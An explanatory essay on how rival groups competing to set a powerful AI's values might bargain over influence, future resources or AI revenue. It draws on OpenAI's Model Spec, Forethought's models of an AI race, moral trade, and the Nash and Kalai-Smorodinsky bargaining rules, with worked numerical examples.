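# Bargaining and Resource-Sharing Among Groups Competing to Set an AI's Values

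## What is being divided, and who is competing for it?

An AI system follows goals and rules that people choose for it, partly in training and partly through later instructions. Anyone who can choose these is a value-setter, whether a company, a state, a political or religious movement, or one person. Disagreements between value-setters matter little for ordinary software, but they could matter a great deal if one AI became powerful enough to shape everyone's future. Philosophers and AI researchers have therefore looked for ways rival groups could share the result instead of fighting for all of it. They have proposed bargains over future resources, voting schemes inside a single AI, rules that people adopt before they know who will come out ahead, and promises to give away part of the money AI earns.

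### How one company sets values now

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026, it announced a version built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets boundaries and trains models to respect them; developers direct their own applications inside those boundaries; and users direct the model's work subject to both.

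OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March before the revision, describes a "chain of command" for cases where these people want different things. Each policy and instruction has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. For example, no user or developer can lift the hard rule against helping someone make a bomb. The rule against abuse is only a default, so the model should generally comply when a user asks to be mocked.

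The autumn revision left this structure alone. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found that the Spec is still the only source of instructions at the top level. He disliked that OpenAI moved a rule about controlling the side effects of a model's actions down to a level that users can override, and that it cut back passages telling the model to love humanity and be curious.

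Mowshowitz can object in public, but he has no vote. Any OpenAI employee may propose a change to the Spec, and a group drawn from several of the company's departments approves the final text. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI also surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, found that they largely agreed with the Spec, and adopted some changes where they disagreed. It introduced the survey by saying that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, but OpenAI decided which of the respondents' views to adopt.

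Setting an AI's values requires both writing them down and getting the AI to follow them. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec. Every scheme for sharing control over an AI rests on the large assumption that the AI will do what the parties agreed.

### From disagreement to a winner-takes-all outcome

The Model Spec doesn't shut anyone out permanently, since people who dislike it can use another company's model and governments can pass laws. The worry is that this could change in an intelligence explosion, a period of runaway progress when AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. A lead of a few months might then grow until no rival could close it. A lead large enough to let one side take control of nearly all future resources is called a decisive strategic advantage. A side with this advantage could direct its AI by its own values alone, because the others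 would have no means to resist and nothing to offer in exchange.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a scenario in its essay *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) in which great powers such as the United States and China make no agreement in advance. By the time one of them pulls ahead, it is too late to negotiate.

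Greater capability also pushes values further apart, as Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill explain in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). People with very different worldviews agree today that health, wealth and autonomy are good, largely because these things help with almost any goal. Once technology has supplied them in plenty, what remains is whatever each view values for its own sake. For example, a hedonist thinks that only pleasant experience matters, while someone else might think that a good life consists in getting what one prefers. Both now want people to be healthy. With far more power to reshape lives, the hedonist might aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which the other could regard as close to worthless. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to two walkers who start from the same spot and are bound to be near each other after ten metres,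 but may not be after a hundred miles. A disagreement that is tolerable now could therefore later mean that one side's ideal future contains almost nothing the other side values.

There is a case against a single winner even for an onlooker who has no side. A lone autocrat could impose parochial values and leave nobody anywhere else to go. Two surviving systems would at least allow comparison and competition, as Forethought points out, and also moral trade, an exchange that each side considers a moral improvement. (Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter, so Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering.)

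Nobody knows how likely the winner-takes-all outcome is. It requires a lead that compounds, an AI that reliably obeys its owner, and rivals who can neither copy the leader nor stop it in time. If any of these conditions fails, the result is probably a more familiar contest among several powers. But even a modest chance of losing everything may be reason enough to want a deal, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down.

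AI companies say that they do not want a single winner either. In *People must remain in control of the future*, from late November 2026, OpenAI favours an industry in which many firms can succeed over a race with a "sole winner". It proposes shared safety standards and limits on how far AI may outstrip people, but it does not propose a way of dividing anything.

### Influence, resources and money

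The schemes that do propose a division differ in what they divide, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

Some proposals would divide influence over a single AI's decisions, so that what it does reflects a mixture of the groups' values. A moral parliament, in which delegates for different moral views bargain and vote, is one such scheme. As an example of such a mixture, Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagined deep ecologists and animal welfarists racing to build the first artificial general intelligence. The ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, suffering included, while the welfarists want to end that suffering even if most habitats are lost. A joint plan could remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no large animal depends on, and keep some of everything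 for diversity.

Others would divide future resources, such as energy, raw materials and, in the long run, other stars. Each party uses its share as it likes, so nobody has to agree on a joint plan. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, most people have fairly common-sense ideas of a good future and settle the Milky Way. A small group of total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, takes all the other galaxies within reach. Each side gets a future nearly as good as it could be by its own standards.

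Whether groups do better to share resources or split them depends on their values. Someone who prizes bliss and someone who prizes wisdom might do best with one society of people who are both blissful and wise, since the same resources then serve both values. Two believers who agree that worship matters most, but worship different gods, have no such joint project and would do better to split the resources.

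The last thing being divided is the money that AI earns. A gain-sharing pledge is an advance promise to give part of it away. Receiving a share does not necessarily give people any say over the AI's values. Suppose a company earns 1,000 from its AI and gives 10 to each of the ten people in a village. One villager thinks the AI should refuse to help design factory farms, but the company thinks it should help. She gets her 10, but the AI still helps design factory farms. OpenAI's survey, by contrast, let people give their views on the rules but had nothing to do with dividing revenue.

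Money can buy the other things under some arrangements. Forethought notes that if governments auction rights to sunlight or stars, wealth buys a share of them. It does not if those resources stay in common ownership or nobody may transfer them. The villager could also spend her 10 on campaigning. The pledge includes none of this, so a company could pay everything it promised and still make every decision about its AI alone.

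### Some terms from bargaining theory

Tomasik's race illustrates most of the vocabulary. A party's *utility* for an outcome is a number that measures how much it wants that outcome. The utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Tomasik gives each side 100 for complete victory and 0 for defeat. Each side has its own scale, so a utility of 60 for both the ecologists and the welfarists does not mean that the two groups are equally happy.

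The *disagreement point* is what each party can expect if there is no deal. If winning is worth 100 and the two sides are evenly matched, it is 50 for each. Tomasik guesses that the compromise over wild animals would be worth about 60 to each side, so both should take it. But if the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning, the disagreement point would be 80 for them and 20 for the welfarists, and the ecologists would have no reason to accept 60. Bargains therefore favor the more powerful side, or as Tomasik puts it, "might makes right". A group with no chance of winning the race has a disagreement point of roughly zero and little to bargain with.

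Economists call an outcome *Pareto-efficient* if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Judged beforehand, the race is not Pareto-efficient, because the compromise is better for both sides. A total victory for the ecologists is Pareto-efficient once it has happened, because the welfarists could then gain only if the ecologists gave up some of their 100. Pareto efficiency is therefore a test for waste, and a very unfair outcome can pass it.

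A party has *diminishing returns* if each extra unit of resources is worth less to it than the one before. People who want a pleasant life for themselves and their descendants are like this, since a second galaxy would add little to the first. A party has *linear values* if twice the resources are always worth twice as much to it. A total utilitarian is like this if each new galaxy has room for as many happy lives as the last. A party with diminishing returns would rather have a guaranteed half of the resources than a coin flip for all of them, while a party with linear values is indifferent. Linear values therefore make it harder to reach a deal that benefits everyone. Forethought thinks large gains from trade are unlikely where such values predominate on all sides, and suspects that great wealth and AI-assisted reflection would make them more common than they are now.

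### Where the ideas came from

The parliament was first designed for one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. In a 2009 blog post, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a model he was developing with Toby Ord, in which each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to how probable the person finds it. The model was later applied to groups and AI. Tomasik's 2013 essay started from actual conflict. He wanted above all to reduce suffering and expected to be in a minority, and he drew on the political scientist James Fearon, who had argued that two states with perfect information should always prefer a negotiated division to a war.

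Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) proposed the common good principle, a norm that developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Bostrom also suggested that firms could promise to distribute profits above some very high threshold, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues developed into a detailed proposal in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). Forethought's two essays returned to bargaining. Moorhouse and MacAskill asked in 2025 whether trade between moral views could lead to a very good future even if people never agree, and the 2026 essay is about whether some deals have to be made before anyone knows who is winning.

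### Other ways to settle the question

Bargaining takes the parties' values as they are. An alternative is to try to discover the correct values and give the AI those. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of succeeding at this under the right conditions. This view has some merit, since two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia may differ only over its likely consequences, and a superintelligent adviser could perhaps settle that. But people who start with different values and different ideas of how to reflect may reach very different conclusions without making any errors, and some will not care to act on what they find. OpenAI similarly says of its own models that intelligence alone does not determine which ethical trade-offs to make. These are reasons to doubt that people's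 values will converge, but they don't prove that convergence will fail. Relying on convergence would leave one value-setter with all the power in the meantime, and if it failed, nobody else could correct the outcome.

One advantage of majority voting over bargaining is that it gives the weak as much say as the strong, but it ignores how much people care. Forethought warns that a majority could ban things that it has little use for but a minority values highly. In the galaxies example, the common-sense majority could vote to leave everything beyond the Milky Way empty, even though this would gain it almost nothing and deny the total utilitarians almost everything they wanted.

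People could also postpone the choice until they are wiser. Many who write about the long-term future favour this, because a society that divides the stars before thinking hard about how to use them may regret it. Forethought answers that some deals are possible only while no party knows the outcome, just as a homeowner can insure against lightning only before it strikes. Postponing also requires its own agreement, because it works only if nobody uses the delay to get ahead.

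## Why would a side that might win everything agree to share?

A side that expects to win the competition to set an AI's values has a reason to turn down a deal, since it would give away resources it could probably have taken. But it might also lose and end up with almost nothing. How much that risk should worry it depends largely on what it wants the resources for.

### A model with two powers

Forethought considers a simple case in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. With a deal, they divide the 10,000 between them. Each side's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Its utility is 4 with 10,000 units and 0 with 1 unit.

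Suppose both sides think the odds are even. Racing then gives each an expected utility of 2, halfway between 4 and 0. A guaranteed 100 units would also give each side a utility of 2, so 100 units is its *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed amount it considers exactly as good as the gamble. The gamble yields far more on average, about 5,000 units. Together the two sides need only 200 units to be as well off as they would be racing. The other 9,800 are the *surplus*, the amount left to divide after each side receives its certainty equivalent. Any split that gives each side more than 1% of the total is better for both than racing, though choosing one of these splits is a separate problem.

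If one side's chance of winning is *p*, its certainty equivalent (the guaranteed amount it values as much as the gamble) is 10^(4*p*) units, and its rival's is 10^(4(1 − *p*)). When the favourite has a 90% chance, it needs 3,981 of the 10,000 units and the underdog needs 2.5, which leaves a surplus of 6,016. The surplus falls to about 3,689 at 95% and to 879 at 99%. The favourite prefers a guaranteed 5,000 units to the gamble until its chance of winning passes about 92%, so both sides accept an even split only if each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning.

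More lopsided deals remain possible beyond that point. A favourite with a 99% chance of winning would still be better off with a guaranteed 95% of everything than with the race. Its rival would be much better off with the other 500 units, because its small chance of winning is worth only 1.1 units to it. The surplus also tends to shrink as a race goes on and a leader emerges, so the timing of a deal matters.

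### How much depends on the assumptions

Forethought chose these numbers for illustration, and changing them can change the answer a great deal.

The surplus from a deal depends partly on how much the loser of a race would keep. If the loser kept 100 units instead of 1, losing would have a utility of 2, and a race at even odds would have a utility of 3. Each side would then want at least 1,000 guaranteed units, and the surplus would fall from 9,800 to 8,000. A side that expects its rival to treat it mercifully if it loses therefore has less reason to make concessions for a deal.

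Sharing also becomes more attractive as the prize grows. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2018 talk, Eric Drexler asked what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources, and argued that cooperating would be a safer way to be better off than fighting over them. This is true in the logarithmic model. If the two powers raced only for the 20 units they hold today, and the loser still fell to 1, each would want at least 4.5 units, or 22% of the total, to call off the race. If they raced for 20,000 units, each would want at least 141, which is less than 1%.

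When both sides have linear values, sharing creates no surplus, however large the prize. At even odds, each side expects 5,000.5 units from the race, the average of 10,000 for winning and 1 for losing. Together they expect 10,001 units, one more than they have to share, because the loser's single unit comes on top of the prize. A side with linear values doesn't mind risk, so it won't give up anything to avoid it. Other odds change which side expects more, but they don't create a surplus.

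A deal again creates a surplus if conflict would destroy part of the prize. Suppose the race destroys a fifth of it, so that the winner gets 8,000 units. Two sides that value resources linearly and have even odds now value the race at 4,000.5 units each, so a deal has a surplus of 1,999. The surplus is the same at any odds, but a strong favourite will not accept half. A side with a 90% chance of winning needs 7,200 units. An even split suits both sides only if each has between about a 38% and a 62% chance of winning.

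The damage need not come from war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, an article from October 2026, warns that humanity could lose control of AI altogether in an arms race, and then neither side would get the prize. (The article is *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).)

For a side that values resources linearly, a one-in-five chance of losing the whole prize is as bad as the certain loss of a fifth of it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's, because of the many risks it raises. If so, the likely winner should want to stop the race, but it will share only if that is necessary to stop it. A likely winner that could win quickly and without damage would avoid no losses by making a deal.

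Both sides can gain from sharing even if only one of them dislikes risk. Tomasik compares this to ordinary insurance, where a loss of a few million dollars matters little to the insurer but a great deal to the customer. Suppose two powers have even odds of winning all 10,000 units of a resource. One with linear values would need about 5,000 units to agree to share, while one with logarithmic values would need only about 100. A split of 6,000 to 4,000 would therefore leave both clearly better off.

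Some parties might prefer gambling for everything to sharing. Tomasik imagines one that wants to build a single happy brain and thinks the brain's value grows with the square of its size. Half the matter in the universe would give this party only a quarter of the full value, while an even chance of all the matter is worth half of it. Tomasik thinks such parties are rare. Even they could do better than a destructive race by agreeing to a lottery for the undamaged prize. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, describes a small-scale version of such a lottery, in which two people would each rather work alone on their own Sunday project than join the other's, but would both prefer to toss a coin and work together on the winner's project.

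### When both sides expect to win

Forethought assumes that the two powers agree on the odds. Tomasik wondered why animals and states fight when they could divide the prize in proportion to their chances of winning, and he suggests that they may disagree about those chances. Each side also has an incentive to deceive the other about its strength.

An AI race could make this worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts pervasive uncertainty about the balance of power and fear of being overtaken. Uncertainty alone would not rule out a deal, since two powers with no idea who is ahead should put the odds near even, where the surplus is largest. A deal becomes harder if each side instead assumes the odds favour it.

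Two powers that each give themselves a 90% chance of winning can't both be right, but they can still make a deal if their utility is logarithmic. Each demands 3,981 of the 10,000 units, which leaves 2,038. If each gives itself a 95% chance, each demands 6,310 and no division satisfies both. Linear utility leaves no room for this overconfidence. If each side gives itself a 60% chance, they demand about 12,000 units between them, and only the prospect of damage could bring them to agree.

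The table shows how overconfident the sides can be and still agree to a deal under different assumptions. It includes the case where utility equals the square root of resources, so returns diminish less steeply than with logarithmic utility.

| Assumption | Each side's certainty equivalent at even odds | Surplus at even odds | Highest chance both can give themselves and still accept an even split |
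|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility, loser gets 1 | 100 | 9,800 | 92% |
| Logarithmic utility, loser keeps 100 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 85% |
| Square-root utility, loser gets 1 | 2,550 | 4,900 | 70% |
| Linear values, conflict destroys a fifth | 4,000.5 | 1,999 | 62% |
| Linear values, no damage | 5,000.5 | none | just under 50% |

Moderate overconfidence therefore prevents a deal only when the sides were already close to indifferent about making one. Nobody has measured how much risk real leaders would accept when galaxies are at stake, so we don't know whether they are closer to the top or the bottom of the table.

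### Gains from wanting different things

Two sides can also gain from sharing because they want different things, even if neither minds risk. In one of Ord's examples of moral trade, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares mainly about animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but eats meat. She agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if he stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice in return for a larger gain for the cause they care about more.

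People who directly oppose each other can trade too. If Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun control charity, the donations would roughly cancel out, so they can agree to give the money to Oxfam instead. Ord points out that this works even if both are somewhat overconfident. If each thinks their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each sees the two political donations as a net $500 for their own cause. Giving $2,000 to Oxfam is still better if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar given to their own side.

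In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (2025), the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc asked about 4,300 Americans whether they would accept hypothetical deals of this kind with their opponents. In the first survey, 86% agreed to redirect $100 from their political party to a charity if a supporter of the other party did the same, and 73% agreed to a similar deal over abortion. The second survey ran in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign and included only Democrats and Republicans. 83% still agreed, though strong partisans were less willing (78%) than moderate ones (88%). It made almost no difference whether the person on the other side was a moderate or a strong partisan.

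Respondents gave up nothing by giving these answers, and $100 is far less than the future of a civilisation. The first survey also suggests that such deals could be hard to sell to the public. Pelc told some respondents that members of Congress trade votes, expecting this to make moral trade seem normal, but they became less willing to trade. Tomasik similarly mentions that offering people money to give up a sacred value can make them more stubborn, although they may concede it in return for something else they hold sacred.

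Larger groups have made real trades of this kind. In 1987 the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. Pelc counts more than 140 such swaps since. Both sides may value the forest, but they weigh it differently against other things.

Two sides that want different future resources can both gain by dividing them. Tomasik imagines a race between one side that wants planets, for their iron and carbon, and another that wants stars, for their energy. Suppose there are 100 of each, and each side values every item of its preferred kind at 3 and every item of the other kind at 1. If they race for everything at even odds, each has an expected value of 200. If one takes all the planets and the other all the stars, each gets 300. Both sides have linear values, so the gain comes entirely from their different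 tastes.

The plan for dividing the galaxies works for the same reason. The common-sense majority has little use for anything beyond the Milky Way, and the total utilitarians don't care where their happy people live. Suppose a million galaxies are within reach and the utilitarians have a 10% chance of winning them all. Without a deal, they expect a tenth of what they want. If they agree to leave the Milky Way to the majority, they get nearly all of it, and the majority no longer faces a 10% chance of losing its home.

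Parties can also trade across possible states of the world. In an example from Forethought, Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that resources will do 100 times as much moral good as usual. Ben values resources equally in both cases. Each starts with 50 units. Ben promises Ava all 50 of his units if the 10% case happens, and she promises him 6 of hers if it doesn't. Her expected moral impact rises from 545 to about 1,040, and Ben's expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4.

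Sometimes both sides can use the same resources at once. Forethought's 2026 essay *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes two people who each control a galaxy, one of whom cares about pleasure and the other about freedom. The first could make her society freer with little loss of pleasure, and the second could make his more pleasant with little loss of freedom. If each blended galaxy achieves 90% of what each person could achieve in a galaxy run entirely their own way, the two galaxies together give each person the value of 1.8 galaxies instead of 1. If the blend achieves only 50%, each gets exactly 1, so neither gains from blending.

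### Goods that many people value a little

Even a perfect blend can at most double what each of two equal parties gets. A hundredfold gain would require a single way of using resources that was nearly ideal for a hundred value systems, and Forethought doubts that one usually exists. It is more hopeful about moral public goods, things many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for them. The economist Milton Friedman gave the example of poverty relief in 1962, saying he might be willing to contribute if everyone else did, but not otherwise.

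Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values their own simulations 1,000 times as much as the shared good and cares nothing for anyone else's simulations. If one galaxy's worth of the shared good counts as 1, each person gets 1,000 when everyone chooses simulations and 1,000,000 when everyone chooses the shared good.

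Each would do slightly better by keeping their own simulations while the others switched, for a total of 1,000,999. Governments deal with this kind of free-riding by taxing everyone. Forethought had hoped that voluntary contracts might replace taxes once people had superintelligent help, but found the problem surprisingly hard to avoid. People might even alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good, so that they had no reason to pay for it.

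Pooling resources would help two great powers less than it would help a million people. Two parties gain from it only if each values the shared goal more than half as much as its private one. At the ratio in the example, pooling is worthwhile only with more than 1,000 participants. The large gains therefore depend on many people within each power having a say over its resources, and two rulers bargaining for themselves would miss them.

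A broad electorate might also prefer narrower projects. In another of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values benefits to her nation 100 times as much as benefits that everyone in the world values. She would rather pool resources with a billion compatriots than with all 10 billion people, because the global pool would be only ten times larger and would fund something she values a hundredth as much. Blocs like hers could then spend generously on public goods but have nothing to offer each other.

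The result also depends on how people respond to a bargain. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, however much good each dollar does. If they keep doing so, they will not give more when they coordinate. And if a person's private wants are fully met at some level of wealth, a single ruler might fund more of the shared good than millions of people would, since only one person's wants have to be met first.

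### The case against sharing

A deal is hardest to reach when both sides have linear values and very specific aims. Two people could both be classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, and still disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them with the fewest resources. With the power to rebuild whole galaxies, each might regard the other's choice as close to worthless. A mixture of the two choices would be mediocre for both. Neither would accept a lower expected gain to avoid risk, so dividing the galaxies would give them no more than they already expected from the race.

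Similar values can be harder to combine than distant ones. Two believers who worship different gods would each probably gain more from a deal with an environmentalist than from one with each other, because the same planet can be used for both worship and conservation. Forethought calls this a "narcissism of small differences". Pelc describes the opposite extreme, a population in which each person cares about a different issue and is indifferent to all the others. With frictionless trade, these people could do as well overall as a population in complete agreement. He also warns that trade becomes harder when every issue lines up with a single political divide, as has been happening in the United States. Rival powers would have the same problem if each came to oppose whatever the other wanted.

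Linear values may also become more common. As people grow richer, they satisfy the wants that level off and spend the rest of their money on wants that don't. These remaining wants need not be altruistic. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or an endless supply of shrines to themselves. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. It takes this as weak evidence that even people with vastly more wealth would not spend a much larger share of it on altruistic causes. People with linear values are also more willing to take risky bets with high average returns, so they may end up with most of the resources.

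Some desires are purely competitive. A ruler who cares only about having more than a rival gains nothing from a larger total, and doesn't mind if conflict destroys a fifth of the prize if he ends up with the rest. No division can make two such rulers better off at once.

Finally, a favourite with linear values has little to gain from a deal, even when the two sides' aims are perfectly compatible. If it has a 90% chance of winning, it already expects 90% of the most it could get, so a deal can improve its prospects by at most about 11%, while the underdog's could improve tenfold. The favourite's consent matters most, but it has the least reason to agree, so a small drawback or a little distrust could be enough to make it refuse.

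These objections are strong when a group wants one thing without limit, but few groups today do. Today's leaders would negotiate any deal in the near future, and they have not yet had the wealth or the centuries of reflection that might make their values linear. They also want their own people to survive, and guaranteeing that would take only a tiny share of the universe's resources.

That suggests a much smaller bargain than an even split, in which the winner leaves the loser 1% of the resources. In the logarithmic model at even odds, this promise makes the race worth about 995 guaranteed units to each side, up from 100, if both trust the winner to keep it. For a favourite with a 90% chance of winning, the value rises from 3,981 to about 6,250. If that favourite had linear values instead, the promise would reduce its expected 9,000 units by about 80, and even a slight concern for its own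 people's survival could make that loss worth accepting.

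## How do bargaining rules choose one division, and what do threats do to it?

Two sides that would both rather share than race still have to choose a division, and there are usually many that both would accept. In Forethought's model with even odds, each power would accept any share above 1% of the resources. A bargaining rule picks one of these divisions based only on how much each party wants each possible outcome and what each would get without a deal.

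Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide. A has linear values, so its utility is the number of units it receives. B has diminishing returns, and its utility is the square root of the number it receives, so 25 units give it a utility of 5 and all 100 give it 10. If they fail to agree, both get nothing.

### Nash's rule

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that the parties should choose whichever division makes the product of their gains as large as possible. Two parties would maximise

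(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B),

where *u* is a party's utility under the deal and *d* is its utility at the disagreement point. With more parties, the product has one factor for each. (Some versions of the moral parliament use the same product to settle disputes between moral theories.)

In the example, both values of *d* are zero. If A receives *x* units, the product is *x* × √(100 − *x*). This is about 354 for an even split, 385 when A has two thirds and 358 when A has 80 units. The product is largest when A has exactly two thirds, so A gets 66.7 units and B gets 33.3.

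Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, lists the four conditions that only this rule satisfies together. The division must be Pareto-efficient, so the parties leave no units unused. Parties in identical positions must get identical results; if B had linear values too, each would get 50. The scale on which a party states its utility must not matter. If B multiplied all its utilities by ten, the product would be ten times as large for every division, so the same division would still be best. Removing options that the parties would not have chosen must not change the outcome. If a treaty barred A from holding more than 70 units, A would still get 66.7.

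Rival powers have no arbitrator to apply these conditions, but a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982 gives a reason to expect a similar result from ordinary haggling. Two parties with linear values take turns proposing a division, and each refusal multiplies the value of the prize to both by a number δ below 1. If the proposer can secure a share *s*, the other party could refuse and secure *s* as the proposer one round later, which is worth δ*s* to it now. The proposer therefore has to offer δ*s* and keeps the rest, so *s* = 1 − δ*s*, or *s* = 1/(1 + δ). When the parties are very impatient, with δ at 0.5, the first proposer gets two thirds of the prize. When δ is 0.99, the first proposer gets only 50.25%. As the parties become more patient, the result approaches Nash's even split.

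The model assumes that nothing changes during the talks except how much the parties have lost by waiting. In an AI race, a leader that is pulling further ahead might stall to improve what it would get without a deal, which would give its rival reason to settle quickly on worse terms.

### Equal fractions of what each could hope for

In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected the last of Nash's conditions and proposed a different rule. It gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, which it would get by taking everything and leaving the other party no better off than with no deal. A's largest gain is 100 and B's is 10, so the rule requires *x*/100 = √(100 − *x*)/10. This gives A 61.8 units. B gets the other 38.2, which are worth 6.18 to it, or 61.8% of its maximum.

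Kalai and Smorodinsky's reason for replacing Nash's condition matters for AI because an AI's growing abilities will keep adding options. Suppose two powers share an AI, and each would score 100 for total victory and 0 for total defeat. Their best available compromise is worth 75 to each. A better AI then finds a plan worth 100 to the first power and 70 to the second, and all the old options remain. Under Nash's rule they switch to the new plan, so the second power loses 5 because the AI improved. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would instead have them hold a lottery between the new plan and total victory for the second power, with odds that give each an expected score of about 77.

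*Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) makes the same criticism of Nash's rule in machine learning, where a more flexible model could serve some groups worse. For two parties, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is the only rule that avoids this problem and is also efficient, symmetric and independent of the units of utility. Garrido-Merchán is mistaken in saying that it depends on the units, because if B multiplies its utilities by ten, its largest possible gain also grows tenfold, and the fraction of that gain it receives stays the same. With three or more parties, no rule meets all four conditions, and the rule's supporters have to weaken the one about new options.

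The drawback is that divisions nobody would choose can now affect the result. If a treaty capped A's holdings at 70 units, A's largest possible gain would fall from 100 to 70, and its share would drop from 61.8 to 49.7, even though the treaty would still allow it 61.8. A party could therefore gain by persuading others to rule out the outcomes most favorable to its rival before the talks begin.

Both rules avoid comparing the two parties' utilities directly. A rule that gave the parties equal gains would have to compare them, so its result would depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. In the example, it would give A 9.5 units and B 90.5 only because A's utility scale runs to 100 and B's to 10.

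### Why power pays and diminishing returns cost

Suppose that A can guarantee itself 40 units without a deal, while B would still get nothing. A's gain is now *x* − 40, and the product (*x* − 40) × √(100 − *x*) is largest when A gets 80. In effect, A first receives its guaranteed 40, and the parties divide the other 60 two to one as before. Each unit that A can guarantee itself adds a third of a unit to its final share. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule works in the same way and gives A 77.1.

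B does badly even when neither side has any power over the other. Because B has diminishing returns, moving one unit from B to A at an even split raises A's gain by 2% but lowers B's by only about 1%, so the product of their gains rises. The product stops rising when A has 66.7 units, where one more unit would add 1.5% to A's gain and take 1.5% from B's. If B's returns diminished faster, with utility equal to the fourth root of its share, A would get 80 units, the same number it gets when it is guaranteed 40.

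Awkwardly, diminishing returns make a side more willing to share, and both rules then give it less because it is easier to satisfy. B still gets 58% of its maximum utility from 33.3 units, so it arguably hasn't lost much. But if the units are galaxies or computing power, a party that accepts a third of them also accepts being the weaker side in every later negotiation.

The rules also pick a division in the lopsided case from Forethought's model, in which both powers have logarithmic utility and the favourite has a 90% chance of winning 10,000 units. Nash's rule gives the favourite about 8,850 units and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule about 8,490. Both divisions are roughly proportional to the chances of winning. Neither rule corrects an imbalance of power, so someone who thinks influence should depend on headcount instead of power would need different weights from the start.

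### When there are three or more parties

Nash's product assumes that the only alternative to a deal among everyone is no deal at all. With three powers, two can also make a deal that leaves out the third. Garrido-Merchán works through a case in which any two can take the whole prize. If all three split it equally, two of them could do better by dropping the other and taking half each. The excluded power could then offer one of them 60%, and so on. No division of 100 units is stable, because every pair would need at least 100 between them, which would take 150 units in total.

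Requiring everyone's consent stops two parties from making a deal at a third's expense, but it can also block deals. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had language models represent three groups, each trying to win the most points for its own group. In games played by GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority voting, and all 15 came at some group's expense. Only two offers passed under unanimity, and both benefited every group.

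In Ali's 60 later games with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, two of the four available plans would have benefited all three groups, and the representative who stood to lose always asked for one of them. The proposer still put such a plan to the vote in only 6 games, while picking at random would have done so in about 30. Once Ali showed the proposer how many groups each plan would benefit, the number rose to 31. Throughout, the voters accepted every plan that helped everyone, and the group that stood to lose always voted no. A veto therefore protected the weaker groups in these games, but the proposer still had to recognize which plans were worth offering. AI delegates may need help with that, at least if they resemble this model.

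### One AI, two owners and different beliefs

Parties can also disagree about what will happen, and then a deal with fixed shares wastes an opportunity. The AI researcher Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considered two owners, perhaps rival states, who build a single AI to act for both. An obvious design would give each owner's utility a fixed weight and have the AI maximise the total. Critch proved that this is generally inefficient if the owners have different beliefs. An efficient AI must judge each owner's interests by that owner's own beliefs, and it must give each owner a weight proportional to

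starting weight × the probability that this owner's beliefs gave to what the AI has observed.

The weight therefore shifts over time towards the owner whose beliefs predicted events better. If the owners share beliefs, the weights stay constant, and the theorem reduces to an older result by the economist John Harsanyi.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that is about to divide a cake. A whole cake is worth 30 to each, half a cake 20 and no cake 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan.

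The formula produces this bet. With equal starting weights, seeing red changes Alice's weight to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's to 0.05. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while splitting it scores 10. Fixed equal weights would favour splitting the cake, and no other fixed weights can produce the bet either.

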